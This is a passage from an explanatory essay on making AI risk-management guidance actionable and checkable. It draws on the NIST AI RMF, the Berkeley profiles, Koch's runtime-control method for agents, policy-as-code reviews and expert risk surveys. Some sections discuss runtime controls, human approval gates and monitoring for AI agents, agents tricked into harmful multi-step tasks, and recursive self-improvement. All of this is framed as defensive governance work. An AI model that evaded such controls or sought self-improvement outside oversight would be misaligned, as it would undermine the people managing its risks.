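This check relies mainly on documents, which the Berkeley rules allow. Barrett and colleagues wanted each piece of their guidance to be "measurable or at least documentable". They began with NIST's concept paper, which describes measures that indicate trustworthiness in "meaningful, actionable, and testable ways", and took this to mean that someone can check the result, with or without a number. Where possible, they aimed for steps that measure a property of the system or, ideally, estimate the risk itself as a probability and consequence. Otherwise, they accepted a record showing that the developer had carried out a specific practice.

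Without that second option, guidance would cover only the risks someone already knows how to measure. Barrett and colleagues tell developers not to ignore a scenario just because they can't yet measure its probability or consequences, especially if the impact could be catastrophic. A company can at least enter the scenario in its risk register and track it.

The rule's weakness is that a company can follow a documented process exactly and still overlook a way its system can be misused. Eight people from the right departments could meet for four hours, work through the whole catalogue and record sixty misuse cases, yet miss one that an ordinary user finds on release day. If they handled the cases they recorded, they would still pass the audit.

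Documents also go out of date. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how developers build responsible-AI measures into working systems. It describes "code–document drift", in which the data, code and settings change while the documentation stays the same. An auditor may then be checking a careful description of an earlier version of the system.

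More measurement would help, but a test can be a poor measure of what matters. Bisconti and Galisai point out that AI benchmarks often reward surface pattern matching and that small changes in the data can cause large drops in performance. It is usually better to check the process and then test a sample of what it produced. The invented company could give an outside red team two days with the assistant, without showing them the list. If the red team finds 20 serious misuse cases and 15 are already on the list, the list covers roughly three quarters of what such a team can find. This figure will be too high if both groups tend to miss the same cases, but it is a much better measure of the list's quality than an attendance record.

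### Risk tolerance and paired indicators

To decide whether the assistant is safe enough to release, the company needs to set its risk tolerance, even if its list of misuse cases is complete. Suppose it will tolerate at most five successful phishing attacks a month through the assistant. It can't count those attacks before release, so it needs proxies it can measure beforehand.

A key risk indicator is a proxy for the level of risk, which here could be the share of phishing tasks in a test set that the assistant completes with its safeguards switched off. A key control indicator is a proxy for how well the safeguards work, such as the share of test attempts they block. The company pairs the two in a rule: if the risk indicator passes a certain value, the control indicator must reach a certain value before release. Campos and colleagues have built a framework for advanced AI around such pairs.

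The numbers here are invented. The company expects 1,000 phishing attempts a month. If the assistant can complete a share *k* of them and the safeguards block a share *c*, the expected number of successful attacks is 1,000 × *k* × (1 − *c*). To keep this at five or fewer, *c* must be at least 1 − 0.005/*k*. The company turns this into a rule with three bands.

| If the assistant completes | then the safeguards must block |
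|---|---|
| up to 10% of the test tasks | at least 95% of attempts |
| more than 10% and up to 50% | at least 99% of attempts |
| more than 50% | The company does not release until it has set a new requirement. |

A rule like this is useful because the company can commit to it before knowing how capable the model will be. An auditor can then check two test results against the table without deciding whether the safeguards seem adequate.

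This estimate is uncertain, however, because the 1,000 attempts are a guess, and twice as many attempts would mean twice as many successful attacks. Attackers also try again when they fail. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, someone who tries ten times has a 9.6% chance of getting through at least once. The company should therefore keep measuring after release. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers identify in advance which events should trigger a new assessment, such as monitoring that shows a safeguard isn't working as expected.

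Someone also has to set the tolerance, and a company eager to release its product has a reason to set it at fifty attacks instead of five. NIST's Playbook advises that decisions about whether to go ahead should remain independent of stakeholders' financial and reputational interests, but doesn't explain how a company could arrange this when its own managers decide. The Playbook also suggests that an organisation consider a "no-go" decision if mapping the risks is prohibitively difficult. Applied strictly, that advice could hold back many general-purpose models, because nobody can list all their possible uses.

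### Wording that allows a check

International standards use "shall", "should" and "may" in the same fixed senses as European standards. Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives, which contains their drafting rules, also sets out a principle of verifiability, under which a document may include only requirements that someone can verify. This excludes phrases such as "sufficiently strong", which are subjective.

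A voluntary framework can be precise without becoming compulsory, because how binding a sentence is doesn't determine how easy it is to check. For example, "The provider should review its misuse list every twelve months" is optional, but anyone who can see the list's history can check whether the provider did so. "The provider shall manage misuse appropriately" is nearly impossible to check, even though it is binding.

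Small phrases can make a check ineffective, as several lines of the Berkeley guidance show. The group looking for misuse cases should include the listed departments "as appropriate", so an auditor can't simply check whether security staff attended, but has to judge whether the company's decision to leave them out was reasonable. Developers should also "plan to revisit" their misuse cases, which a company could satisfy by scheduling a review it never holds. The yearly interval follows an "e.g.", so it is only an example. Companies' own safety policies also contain plenty of this language.

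Barrett and colleagues used these phrases because a three-person start-up, for example, has no marketing department to invite. A drafter can keep this flexibility and still make the practice checkable by requiring a record of each exception.

| Loose wording | Problem | Checkable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Include security staff as appropriate. | The company decides what is appropriate and need not explain. | Include at least one member of the security staff. If nobody is available, the list's owner records why and who took on the role. |
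| Consider using MITRE ATLAS. | Thinking about it is enough. | For each ATLAS tactic, record a misuse case or a reason why the tactic does not apply. |
| Plan to revisit the list periodically. | A plan is enough, and the interval has no limit. | Review the list before each release and within twelve months of the last review. |
| Mitigate serious misuse cases where feasible. | "Serious" and "feasible" have no definition. | Address every case with a rating of "high" or above, or have a named executive sign a reason for accepting the risk. |

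### Deciding where a control belongs

An audit comes too late for some requirements, because an AI agent can take a long series of actions with little supervision, and some actions, such as payments, may be hard to reverse. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, April 2026) proposes a method for deciding which requirements software should enforce while the agent is running. Koch points out that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework even though its agent has no meaningful controls while it runs.

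The method has five steps. The team extracts an objective from a standard or a company policy, and then rewrites it as a control with seven parts:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

A control has seven parts: the person or agent acting (*a*), the type of action (*x*), the thing it affects (*r*), the condition that must hold (*φ*), the decision (*δ*), the evidence (*ε*) and the accountable owner (*o*). The decision can be to allow the action, refuse it, pass it to a human, rewrite it or only log it. For example, under a rule that only approved vendors may receive purchase orders, an agent (*a*) may create a purchase order (*x*) against a vendor's record (*r*) only if the vendor is on the approved list (*φ*). The software allows or refuses the order (*δ*) and keeps a signed record of the decision (*ε*), and the procurement department owns the control (*o*).

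Next, the team uses a rubric to judge whether software could enforce the control at runtime, meaning while the agent is working. A control is a good candidate if:

- the harm must be prevented before the action, because checking afterwards would be too late;
- software can observe the relevant facts in advance;
- the rule is crisp;
- applying it takes little social or ethical judgement;
- mistakes are hard to undo;
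- the software can log the result clearly.

The team then assigns the control to one or more of four layers. Design limits restrict what the agent can reach, runtime rules check its actions, and assurance covers audits, monitoring and incident reviews. The governance layer holds the objectives, thresholds and exceptions. Ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a human by default. Finally, the team names the evidence and the owner for every control.

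Koch works through the example of an agent that buys supplies for a company.

| Requirement | Suitability for a runtime rule | Where the control goes |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors receive purchase orders | High | Design limit on the vendor directory, and a runtime check of the vendor's identity |
| A human approves purchases above €5,000 | High | Runtime gate that waits for human approval |
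| The agent uses only the systems it needs for procurement | High to medium | Design limit on credentials, and runtime authorisation of tools |
| The ranking of suppliers is fair, explainable and open to challenge | Low | Design of the ranking, periodic audits, and human review of exceptions |
| People can attribute and replay every action that changes something | Medium to high | Runtime logging, with storage and replay for assurance |

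The fairness requirement scores low because nobody has a precise rule for a fair ranking that software could apply before each purchase. A team that turned it into a runtime rule would have to use something simpler, such as a quota for small suppliers, and would end up enforcing the quota instead of fairness. The vendor rule works better partly because the agent's design limits it to procurement tools and restricted credentials, which leaves it fewer ways around the approved list.

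Likewise, for the hypothetical email assistant, software can check whether a recipient has written to the business before. Deciding whether an email is manipulative takes judgement, so audits and human review should cover that.

Koch's method is a design proposal, and the purchasing agent is a hypothetical example. Nobody has yet shown that teams using the rubric place controls better than teams without it. Runtime rules also miss some harmful actions. In one test Koch cites, a system that checked each step reduced harmful tool use under attack by 65% on average. Koch suggests judging a control partly by "policy fidelity", or whether it keeps the meaning of the original objective.

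### The gap between policy and code

Nirujan and colleagues reviewed how far developers have got in turning principles into software. They screened 2,131 records from six databases, added studies from citations and recent conferences, and ended up with 44 studies. In November 2026 they described a "Policy-to-Code Gap", meaning that principles such as fairness and human oversight do not specify what developers should implement or monitor, or what should trigger an intervention.

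Several of the 44 studies try to close the gap with "policy as code". A person translates a requirement into a rule that a computer can evaluate, and a program applies the rule at set points between data preparation and release. In the strictest version, the program blocks a new model unless the required evidence is present and meets the policy, so the company doesn't have to rely on someone remembering to look at a checklist. One of the proposals applies stricter checks, including human approval, to higher-risk systems.

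Translating a principle into a rule that can be checked is still the hard part. Nirujan and colleagues found that many approaches still depend on people manually interpreting a principle and encoding it as a rule or threshold. Different people interpret the same principle differently, and their rules go out of date as laws and models change. Automating the check applies a rule consistently but doesn't correct a poor interpretation of the principle.

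Ordinary practice also lags behind the proposals. In a study covered by the review, Foalem and colleagues examined 85 open-source projects that used software libraries for fairness, privacy or explaining a model's outputs. The developers routinely logged technical information such as training metrics, but rarely logged fairness or privacy measures. Other projects probably log even less, since these developers had already chosen to use such tools. Zampetti and colleagues examined 53,925 open-source projects and found that developers adopted lightweight tools for tracking experiments far more often than tools for checking a system after release. The lightweight tools were immediately useful, while the others required developers to restructure their work.

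The review is better evidence of what researchers have proposed than of what works. Many of the studies describe designs or prototypes, and few test them over long periods in production. Selecting the studies also involved a lot of judgement. When two of the reviewers independently decided which full texts to include, their agreement score was only 0.28, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled the conflicts by discussion, but another team might have chosen a noticeably different set.

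### Detailed rules or general aims

People who write standards disagree about how detailed they should be. Supporters of detailed rules have a strong practical case. A small company may have nobody who can work out what "manage misuse" requires, and detailed instructions give it somewhere to start. They also make it harder for a company to interpret a requirement in whatever way suits it.

In the EU, precision also has legal value. A provider that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume it meets the corresponding legal duties. Bisconti and Galisai argue that this works only if the link between standard and law is precise, down to the individual clause. A vague link weakens the presumption and raises the risk of litigation.

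Those who prefer general aims worry that people will do only what is needed to pass the check. If an auditor counts misuse cases, a team can produce sixty trivial ones. A detailed rule also reflects what its drafters knew at the time, and the developers of a new system may know of hazards the drafters never imagined. If following the rules is enough to pass, the developers have little reason to look for those hazards, and after an accident the company can point out that it met every requirement. NIST takes a middle position that leans towards generality. Its *Playbook FAQ* describes the suggested actions as "specific but not too granular" so that they stay non-prescriptive. OWASP likewise presents its procedure as a starting point from which each company should build its own method.

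Much of the disagreement depends on how well people understand the hazard and how much they trust whoever exercises the judgement. Web attacks have been studied for decades, so a detailed list of them is likely to cover most of what a website will face. Nobody has comparable experience with AI agents, so a precise threshold for them may be little more than a guess. But that uncertainty is also a reason to be wary of leaving the judgement entirely to a developer who profits from an early release.

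Drafters can specify a method precisely even when they can't justify a number. Bisconti and Galisai give the example of reproducibility. An AI system may give different outputs for the same input, so a standard can't sensibly demand identical results. It can instead require developers to fix the software versions, repeat the test under controlled changes and report how much the results vary. Where nobody knows a safe threshold, Bisconti and Galisai suggest a staged release, in which the developer gradually gives more people access and watches for early signs of harm.

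This is a reason to set firm rules for the misuse list on attendance, review dates and record-keeping, since such rules take little effort to follow and are easy to check. It is better to let the people who attend decide which misuses of a particular product are plausible, and to have an outside red team test their judgement. The text can also let a company use a different method if the company shows in writing that it deals with the same hazard at least as well. An auditor can assess that claim only if the text states the hazard.

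## Deciding which recommendations are ready

Drafters can't yet write actionable recommendations on some topics. In 2022 the Berkeley team could turn "manage foreseeable misuse" into a list of cases with review dates, but it had no comparable practice for measuring how far an AI system might improve itself. Drafters who have both kinds of topic must choose what to publish now. Waiting until everything is ready leaves developers without guidance in the meantime, but publishing everything makes the usable advice hard to find among recommendations that developers can't yet act on.

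### Ten criteria and one rule

Barrett and colleagues judged their drafts against ten criteria and recommended guidance for version 1.0 of the NIST framework only if it appeared to meet all ten. Otherwise, they put the topic on the roadmap for later versions. The table's last column gives invented examples of what each criterion would exclude.

| Criterion | What the guidance must do | What it would exclude |
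|---|---|---|
| Actionable and clear | Reviewers and test users find it easy to understand and use. It imposes no unreasonable costs and does not limit beneficial innovation. | "Ensure that the model shares human values." |
| Based on citable practice | It rests largely on concepts and sources that outside reviewers, such as the National Academies, would probably accept. | A method the drafters invented last month |
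| Compatible with enterprise risk management | A company can add it to the system it already uses for its other risks. | A separate AI process whose results never reach the risk register |
| Usable across the life cycle | It works at the key stages, from design to decommissioning. | A check that makes sense only before training |
| Compatible with standards and laws | It fits the relevant texts from NIST, ISO, IEC, the engineering body IEEE, the EU and the UN. | A practice that would put a company in breach of the EU AI Act |
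| Measurable or at least documentable | A test or an auditor can check it. | "Foster a spirit of caution." |
| Small and tractable | The drafters can write it with little help, and colleagues can review it quickly. | A test that needs three years of research |
| Modular | If one part fails, the other parts still work. | A scoring system in which every score depends on one unproven measure |
| Low in downside | It stays usable for ten years, and people are unlikely to misuse it in ways that do net harm. | A detailed recipe for an attack |
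| Helpful to NIST's mandate | It serves Congress's instruction to find ways of assessing trustworthiness and reducing risk. | Advice on export controls |

Most of these criteria describe the guidance, but "small and tractable" mainly describes the drafters' workload, and the last one describes NIST's. Barrett and colleagues based the list partly on what companies, public-interest groups and others had told NIST, and they expected the criteria to matter to the agency and its main stakeholders. So "ready" partly means acceptable to them. A practice that would keep many products off the market might prevent a great deal of harm and still fail the cost criterion, though people could disagree about whether the cost is "unreasonable".

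The rule is demanding because a draft must meet all ten criteria. If a draft had an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, its chance of meeting all ten would be about 35% (0.9^10). The real figure would probably be higher, since guidance that follows established practice is also more likely to be clear and to fit existing standards.

Barrett and colleagues seem to have applied the rule less strictly than they stated it. They wrote that their guidance appeared to meet "many key criteria" and named four: small, modular, based on citable practice and helpful to NIST's mandate. They had kept the other six in mind while writing, and the form they gave reviewers covered those same six, mostly through questions with "yes", "no" and "don't know" as answers. It looks as though they judged four criteria themselves and relied on reviewers for the rest, which is a sensible division of work. But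 the paper has no section on the reviewers' answers, and it sets no number of "no" votes that would send a draft back. A team that adopts the rule could fix this by publishing a verdict and a reason for each criterion.

### Seven criteria in 2025

The profile for general-purpose models has seven criteria. Barrett and colleagues kept clarity, use across the life cycle, the measurable-or-documentable test, and compatibility with enterprise risk management and with outside standards and laws. They split "low in downside" into two criteria: people should be unlikely to misread or misapply the guidance in ways that do net harm, and the guidance should remain applicable for ten years.

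Four of the 2022 criteria are missing from the list. The one about NIST's mandate was no longer needed, because the Berkeley group was now publishing its own profile. Smallness is now part of the description of the method, where the authors still aim for small, simple pieces that they can write immediately. Citable practice remains in a weaker form, as a column of resources beside the guidance. Modularity has no obvious replacement.

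Barrett and colleagues have also dropped the condition about unreasonable costs and instead limit costs through the profile's scope. Most of the work falls on the few developers of large general-purpose models. Companies that build products on those models have much less to do, and makers of small, narrow systems can ignore the profile.

The wording is also softer than in 2022, when the authors would recommend guidance "only" if it met the criteria. They now "aim for" guidance that meets them, but they still use the criteria to decide what goes on the roadmap.

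The ten-year criterion is hard to take literally. The team based it in 2022 on the assumption that each cycle of updating the guidance and putting the updates to use would take about ten years, though they noted that NIST had updated its cybersecurity framework after four years and that ISO normally reviews its standards every five. By 2025 the team had annual updates in mind, so the guidance no longer needed to last ten years. It would be more useful to ask how much harm an outdated version could do before someone replaces it.

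### A scale that passed and a measurement that did not

The impact rating scale is a good example of guidance that was ready in 2022. In adapting it from NIST's 2012 guide to information security risk assessments, Barrett and colleagues changed "Nation" to "Nation or society as a whole" and added four factors to the description of a "high" impact:

- failures that could hit several high-stakes fields at once, such as power supply and other essential services;
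- other harms that build up across society, such as the same bias affecting a large share of the population;
- many high-impact uses or misuses beyond the intended one, including use of the system to improve the algorithms or design of leading AI systems;
- large harms from a badly chosen goal, as when a social media algorithm serves extremist content because it maximises the time people spend on the site.

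The recommendation to measure a system's potential for recursive improvement was not ready. The worry is that an AI system could rewrite its own training code or search for a better design, and that the improved version could then do the same. Barrett and colleagues thought it could be valuable to assess how far a system could go in this direction, so that developers could apply stronger safeguards where necessary. But they placed the idea in a group that might need more research before NIST could even consider adding it to a roadmap.

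The team did not publish its verdict on each criterion for these two topics, so the verdicts below are reconstructed from its reasoning and reflect the situation in 2022.

| Criterion | Impact rating scale | Measuring recursive improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Actionable and clear | Pass. The team chooses one of five written levels. | Fail. The team has no procedure to follow. |
| Based on citable practice | Pass. NIST had published the original scale ten years earlier. | Fail. The sources, such as DeepMind's paper on the code-writing system AlphaCode, describe the worry but offer no test. |
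| Compatible with enterprise risk management | Pass. Risk registers normally record impact. | Pass. A register can include a risk that nobody has measured. |
| Usable across the life cycle | Pass. The team can repeat the rating at each stage. | Unclear. Nobody knows at which stage a measurement would mean most. |
| Compatible with standards and laws | Pass. It suits Map 5.1, on the likelihood and size of impacts. | Probably a pass, for lack of any obvious conflict |
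| Measurable or documentable | Pass. An auditor can read the rating and the reasons for it. | Doubtful. A developer could document an attempt, but nobody could judge the result. |
| Small and tractable | Pass. Most of the text already existed. | Fail. It needs research. |
| Modular | Pass. The scale works without any one of the added factors. | Pass. No other guidance depends on it. |
| Low in downside | Doubtful over ten years | Doubtful. A poor test could give false reassurance. |
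| Helpful to NIST's mandate | Pass | Pass |

The scale will become less useful as cutting-edge language models multiply. One of the added factors covers any such model, and in 2022 the team could treat these as a handful of systems like GPT-3 and PaLM. As more appear, more projects will be rated "high," and the ratings will be less helpful for choosing between risks. For general-purpose models, Barrett and colleagues also suggested estimating the harm in numbers, such as potential deaths. This can show that one scenario is orders of magnitude worse than another with the same rating.

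Measuring the extent of recursive improvement was too hard to recommend, but whether a system enables it at all became one of the signs of a "high" impact. In 2022, a developer could answer that question with a few sentences of explanation.

### Checking compatibility by mapping

Compatibility with standards and laws is one of the more laborious criteria to check, because someone has to compare the draft with other texts item by item. The result is a mapping, a table showing which items in two documents correspond and how closely. Barrett and colleagues published a mapping for the 2025 profile as a separate document. It links the profile's guidance to clauses of ISO/IEC 23894, the final EU AI Act and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary pledges by AI companies.

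NIST has published a method for making such tables, *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024). Scarfone and colleagues wrote it for cybersecurity and privacy texts but expect it to work for other kinds of information too. The mapper first writes down who will use the table and why, which kinds of item it compares, in which direction, and how thoroughly. Choosing the items also means choosing a level of detail. A document might contain ten broad aims and a thousand detailed rules, and mapping all thousand rules could take far more time than the benefit to users would justify.

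For each pair of items, the mapper states a relation. In the style that suits two similar documents, the relation can be equal, subset, superset, overlap or none. The mapper also gives a reason, which can rest on the wording, the meaning, or the result of carrying out both items. The choice of reason can change the relation. For example, Scarfone and colleagues compare two nearly identical NIST rules on managing identities and credentials, one of which refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The rules overlap in wording, but they are equal in meaning if both documents use the two words for the same people.

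Part of the Berkeley guidance might look like this in such a table. The relations are illustrative, and another mapper could reasonably disagree with some of them.

| Berkeley item | Compared with | Relation | Reason | Gap to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Damage to or incapacitation of a critical infrastructure sector", in the list of impacts | The same phrase in NIST's 2012 guide | Equal | Wording | None |
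| Impact rating scale | The scale in NIST's 2012 guide | Superset | Meaning | The older scale lacks the four factors for society. |
| Impact rating scale | Map 5.1 | Subset | Result | The scale covers neither likelihood nor benefits. |
| Definition of a misuse case | "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" in the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act | Overlap | Meaning | The draft Act adds misuse that results from interaction with other systems. |
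| Impact rating scale | Govern 2, on accountability | None | Meaning | Someone still has to decide who does the rating. |

The last column is the most useful for a drafter. For example, it shows that a company could rate every impact on the scale and still fall short of Map 5.1 because it had not estimated how likely each impact was.

Mappers bring their own assumptions, so Scarfone and colleagues recommend that they map a representative sample and have other experts review it. They also suggest comparing the documents in the opposite direction, which sometimes reveals relations that the mapper missed.

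Many published mappings contain less than this. A crosswalk, the simplest style, records only that two items are related. In the crosswalk from the AI RMF to ISO/IEC 42001, NIST lists the clause on AI risk treatment beside both Govern 1.3 and Govern 1.4, without stating how much of either it covers. That crosswalk compares individual subcategories, but others are coarser. In one for a draft of ISO/IEC 42005, a standard on impact assessment, NIST (2025) compares whole categories. In the revised crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894, NIST (2025) matches the entire Govern function to a list of clauses that runs from leadership to evaluation. Tables like these help a reader find related passages, but a company that has met one of the clauses can't use them to work out how much of Govern remains.

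NIST also lists crosswalks made by other organisations. According to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, these crosswalks must reflect the AI RMF accurately, link it to a resource that is free to use, and not advertise a product or service. A listing therefore does not mean that NIST has found the two texts equivalent.

Compatible texts also must not conflict, and none of the five relations can express a conflict. Suppose a law requires developers to tell users about a system's remaining risks, while a recommendation tells them to withhold details that would help an attacker. The two texts overlap, but in some cases a developer could not fully obey both. Barrett and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they wanted their reporting guidance to fit the draft EU AI Act, which required providers to report remaining risks to users, but also advised developers to leave out non-obvious details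 of misuse cases. Scarfone and colleagues include a "contrary" relation, but only in a different style of mapping, so a drafter who uses the five set relations should add a column for contradictions.

### Why a full mapping is not evidence of safety

Even a mapping with no gaps does not show that a practice reduces risk, because the mapper compares texts and does not examine AI systems. If two standards both recommend a yearly review of misuse cases, the mapper would correctly record them as equal, even if yearly reviews were far too infrequent. A match may also show only that both standards drew on the same earlier one, such as ISO 31000.

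Vague text is also easier to map to standards than precise text. "Manage risks throughout the life cycle" overlaps with almost every clause on risk in any standard, while "Review the misuse list within twelve months of the last review" overlaps with very few. A drafter who tried to maximize matches would tend to return to the general language that actionable guidance is supposed to replace.

Mapping can still improve a draft. Scarfone and colleagues point out that it reveals ambiguous wording and duplicate items, and they urge mappers to report these problems so that they can be fixed in the next version.

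### Does the rule favour easy topics?

None of the ten criteria concerns how much harm the guidance would prevent. Importance did influence which topics Barrett and colleagues considered, since they had set out to address catastrophic risks. But a serious topic without a procedure had to wait, even if a minor topic with a clear one passed. Recommendations are ranked by risk only after they pass. New hazards are at a particular disadvantage because drafters have no established practice to cite for them.

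The history of the roadmap gives this objection some support. In 2022 the team described five ideas that might need more research before they could join NIST's roadmap:

- a comprehensive set of controls;
- ways to measure whether a system's behaviour matches its designers' goals;
- ways to measure how general a system's abilities are;
- ways to measure its potential for recursive improvement;
- other tools for testing safety and reliability.

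All five were on the group's own roadmap in January 2025, still waiting for guidance.

At the start of 2025, Barrett and colleagues still did not think they knew enough about AI agents in practice to offer much actionable guidance, so they advised great caution. Companies were already releasing products with agent abilities, and the group cited research showing that people could build malicious agents from open-source language models and that simple tricks could get agents to carry out harmful multi-step tasks. The group has since written guidance on agents, but developers who were building them at the time had to work without it.

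Urgency is also separate from readiness, though the two are easy to confuse. In 2024, NIST asked for comments on a draft plan for AI standards. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2024), the draft invited suggestions of topics that might be urgent and described such topics as "ready for standardization". NIST's final plan has a section on priority topics, and a drafter could use such a list to find urgent topics that still lack a workable practice.

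The main argument for the rule is that guidance comes in separate pieces, so nobody has to hold back the finished ones until the rest are ready. Publishing the impact scale did not delay research on recursive improvement, and it gave developers a simple question to answer in the meantime.

Topics can also leave the roadmap, as the profile for general-purpose AI did in 2023. Barrett and colleagues had already included sample guidance for it in the roadmap. For instance, they suggested that developers increase the computing power used in training by no more than three times between rounds of testing, and consider off-switches for data centres. The 2025 profile includes both gradual scaling and emergency shutdown.

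Publishing a recommendation too early can also be dangerous. If a standard recommends a poor test for recursive improvement, a company could run it, get a low score, relax its safeguards and cite the standard as its reason. Without a test, the company would at least have to admit that it didn't know the risk.

This defence works well for risks that develop slowly. It is less convincing when companies are already selling the technology, and it depends on someone working through the roadmap. In the 2025 profile, Barrett and colleagues explain why several topics are not ready, but they don't assign the entries owners or deadlines. A fuller entry for recursive improvement might look like this.

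| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Why it matters | A system that improves itself could gain unexpected abilities, and its safety controls could fail. |
| Criteria not met | Actionable and clear, based on citable practice, small and tractable |
| What would change the verdict | A test that two teams can run separately on the same model with similar results |
| Practice for the meantime | Record whether the system can write or alter the training code of AI models, and rate the possible impact. |
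| Owner and next review | A named drafter, within six months |

For the most serious topics, drafters could also relax the rule and publish provisional guidance that has little established practice behind it. The guidance should still be clear and unlikely to do harm, since confusing or dangerous instructions are worse than none. The text should state which criteria the guidance doesn't meet, so that auditors don't mistake it for settled practice.

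## Ranking recommendations by risk, effect and cost

A recommendation can meet every readiness criterion and still be a poor use of a team's limited time. A developer six weeks from release might find forty recommendations it could carry out but have staff for only ten. Drafters of long documents have a similar problem, because their readers need to know where to start. The Berkeley group's February 2026 profile for AI agents, for example, is 67 pages long, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026).

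Ranking recommendations well requires separating three questions: which risks are largest, which measures reduce them most for their cost, and which steps every developer should take regardless of rank. These questions are easy to confuse. Experts can agree that AI-assisted cyberattacks are among the gravest risks and still know of no measure that would reduce them much, while a cheap fix for a modest risk may deserve to come first.

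### Which risks experts consider largest

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts judged severity only for the risks they knew about, so the number judging each risk ranged from 34 to 163.

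For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, from deaths to loss of privacy. "Substantial" meant, for example, 1 to 99 casualties or a financial loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" went up to a million deaths or $10 billion. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable harm, such as a global collapse of democracy.

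The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do but add no measures specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
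|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive pressure to release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). No risk fell below 5%.

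These numbers support a rough grouping much better than an exact order. The average severity scores of the top five differ by only 0.05 points, and their intervals overlap. The intervals also show only how much the averages might change with a different set of similar experts, so they could all miss the true severity.

The ranking also depends on the measure. False information has almost the same average severity as dangerous capabilities, but a much lower chance of catastrophe. Averaging scores on a five-point scale hides such differences because it treats the steps between levels as equal. Suppose one expert is certain that a risk will cause severe harm, while another gives substantial and catastrophic harm a 50% chance each. Both experts' ratings average 4, but the first expects a financial loss of at most $10 billion and the second a loss of at least $50 billion.

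The order changed again when all the experts, including those who had not rated a given risk, chose up to three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%. Overreliance on AI came eighth, though it was twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may find risks outside their own field more salient, or may care about things the severity scale does not measure.

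The study also helps a drafter decide whom a recommendation should address. The experts considered users and the general public the most vulnerable to these risks. They considered governance bodies, such as regulators, and developers of general-purpose AI the most responsible for managing them.

Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not ask which mitigations work, how hard each risk is to reduce, or what the measures would cost, so their results can't tell a drafter which recommendation to make. The second scenario doesn't fill this gap, because its description was deliberately brief and each expert may have imagined different policies. The estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive pressure fell by about ten percentage points, but this could mean that the risk is easy to reduce, that mitigation is already under way, or only that a high estimate has more room to fall.

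### When a risk matrix gets the order wrong

Companies rarely have 272 experts to consult, and many rank their risks with a matrix. They score each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, then multiply the two scores. This is quick, but it can rank a small risk above a much larger one.

Suppose the company with the email assistant faces two risks next year. Risk A is a phishing campaign run through the assistant, with a 20% chance of happening and a loss of 10 units. Risk B is a flaw that exposes every customer's mailbox at once, with a 0.1% chance and a loss of 10,000 units. The figures are invented.

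| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood score | 4 | 1 |
| Impact score | 2 | 5 |
| Matrix score | 4 × 2 = 8 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Chance of the loss | 20% | 0.1% |
| Size of the loss | 10 | 10,000 |
| Expected loss | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 |

The matrix ranks A first, although B's expected loss is five times as large. This is because the scores show only the order of the levels, not the distance between them. B would cause a thousand times the loss A would if it occurred, but its impact score is only two and a half times as high. A is 200 times as likely as B, and its likelihood score is four times as high. The scores therefore understate the difference in loss far more than the difference in likelihood.

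One fix is to make each level start at ten times the level below it and add the scores instead of multiplying them. For example, likelihood levels 1, 2 and 3 could start at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and impact levels 1 to 5 at 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units. A then scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for impact, for a total of 5. B scores 1 and 5, for a total of 6, so it ranks above A. Rounding can still reverse the order of two similar risks, so the team should compare close cases by expected loss.

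A 0.1% chance of losing 10,000 units has the same expected loss as a certain loss of 10, but a company might survive the smaller loss and not the larger one. The difference matters even more for society, which could not recover from some catastrophes. A risk tolerance addresses this separately by capping the chance of a very large loss, whatever the expected loss.

### Which measures experts think would work

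B being the larger risk doesn't by itself mean that a team should spend its next month on it. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed experts on the measures themselves. They compiled a list from the literature and refined it into 27 measures with the help of a workshop of AI safety experts. Of the 303 experts they invited to assess the measures, 76 completed the survey.

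The respondents considered four risk areas taken from the EU AI Act: disruption of critical sectors; harm to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and harmful bias and discrimination. For each area, they said how far they agreed that a measure would effectively reduce the risk. They could also answer "I don't know" or mark a measure as not yet technically feasible. Finally, they picked the combination of ten measures they thought would work best.

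Uuk and colleagues identified eight priority measures, based on the level of agreement and on how often experts included each one in their ten.

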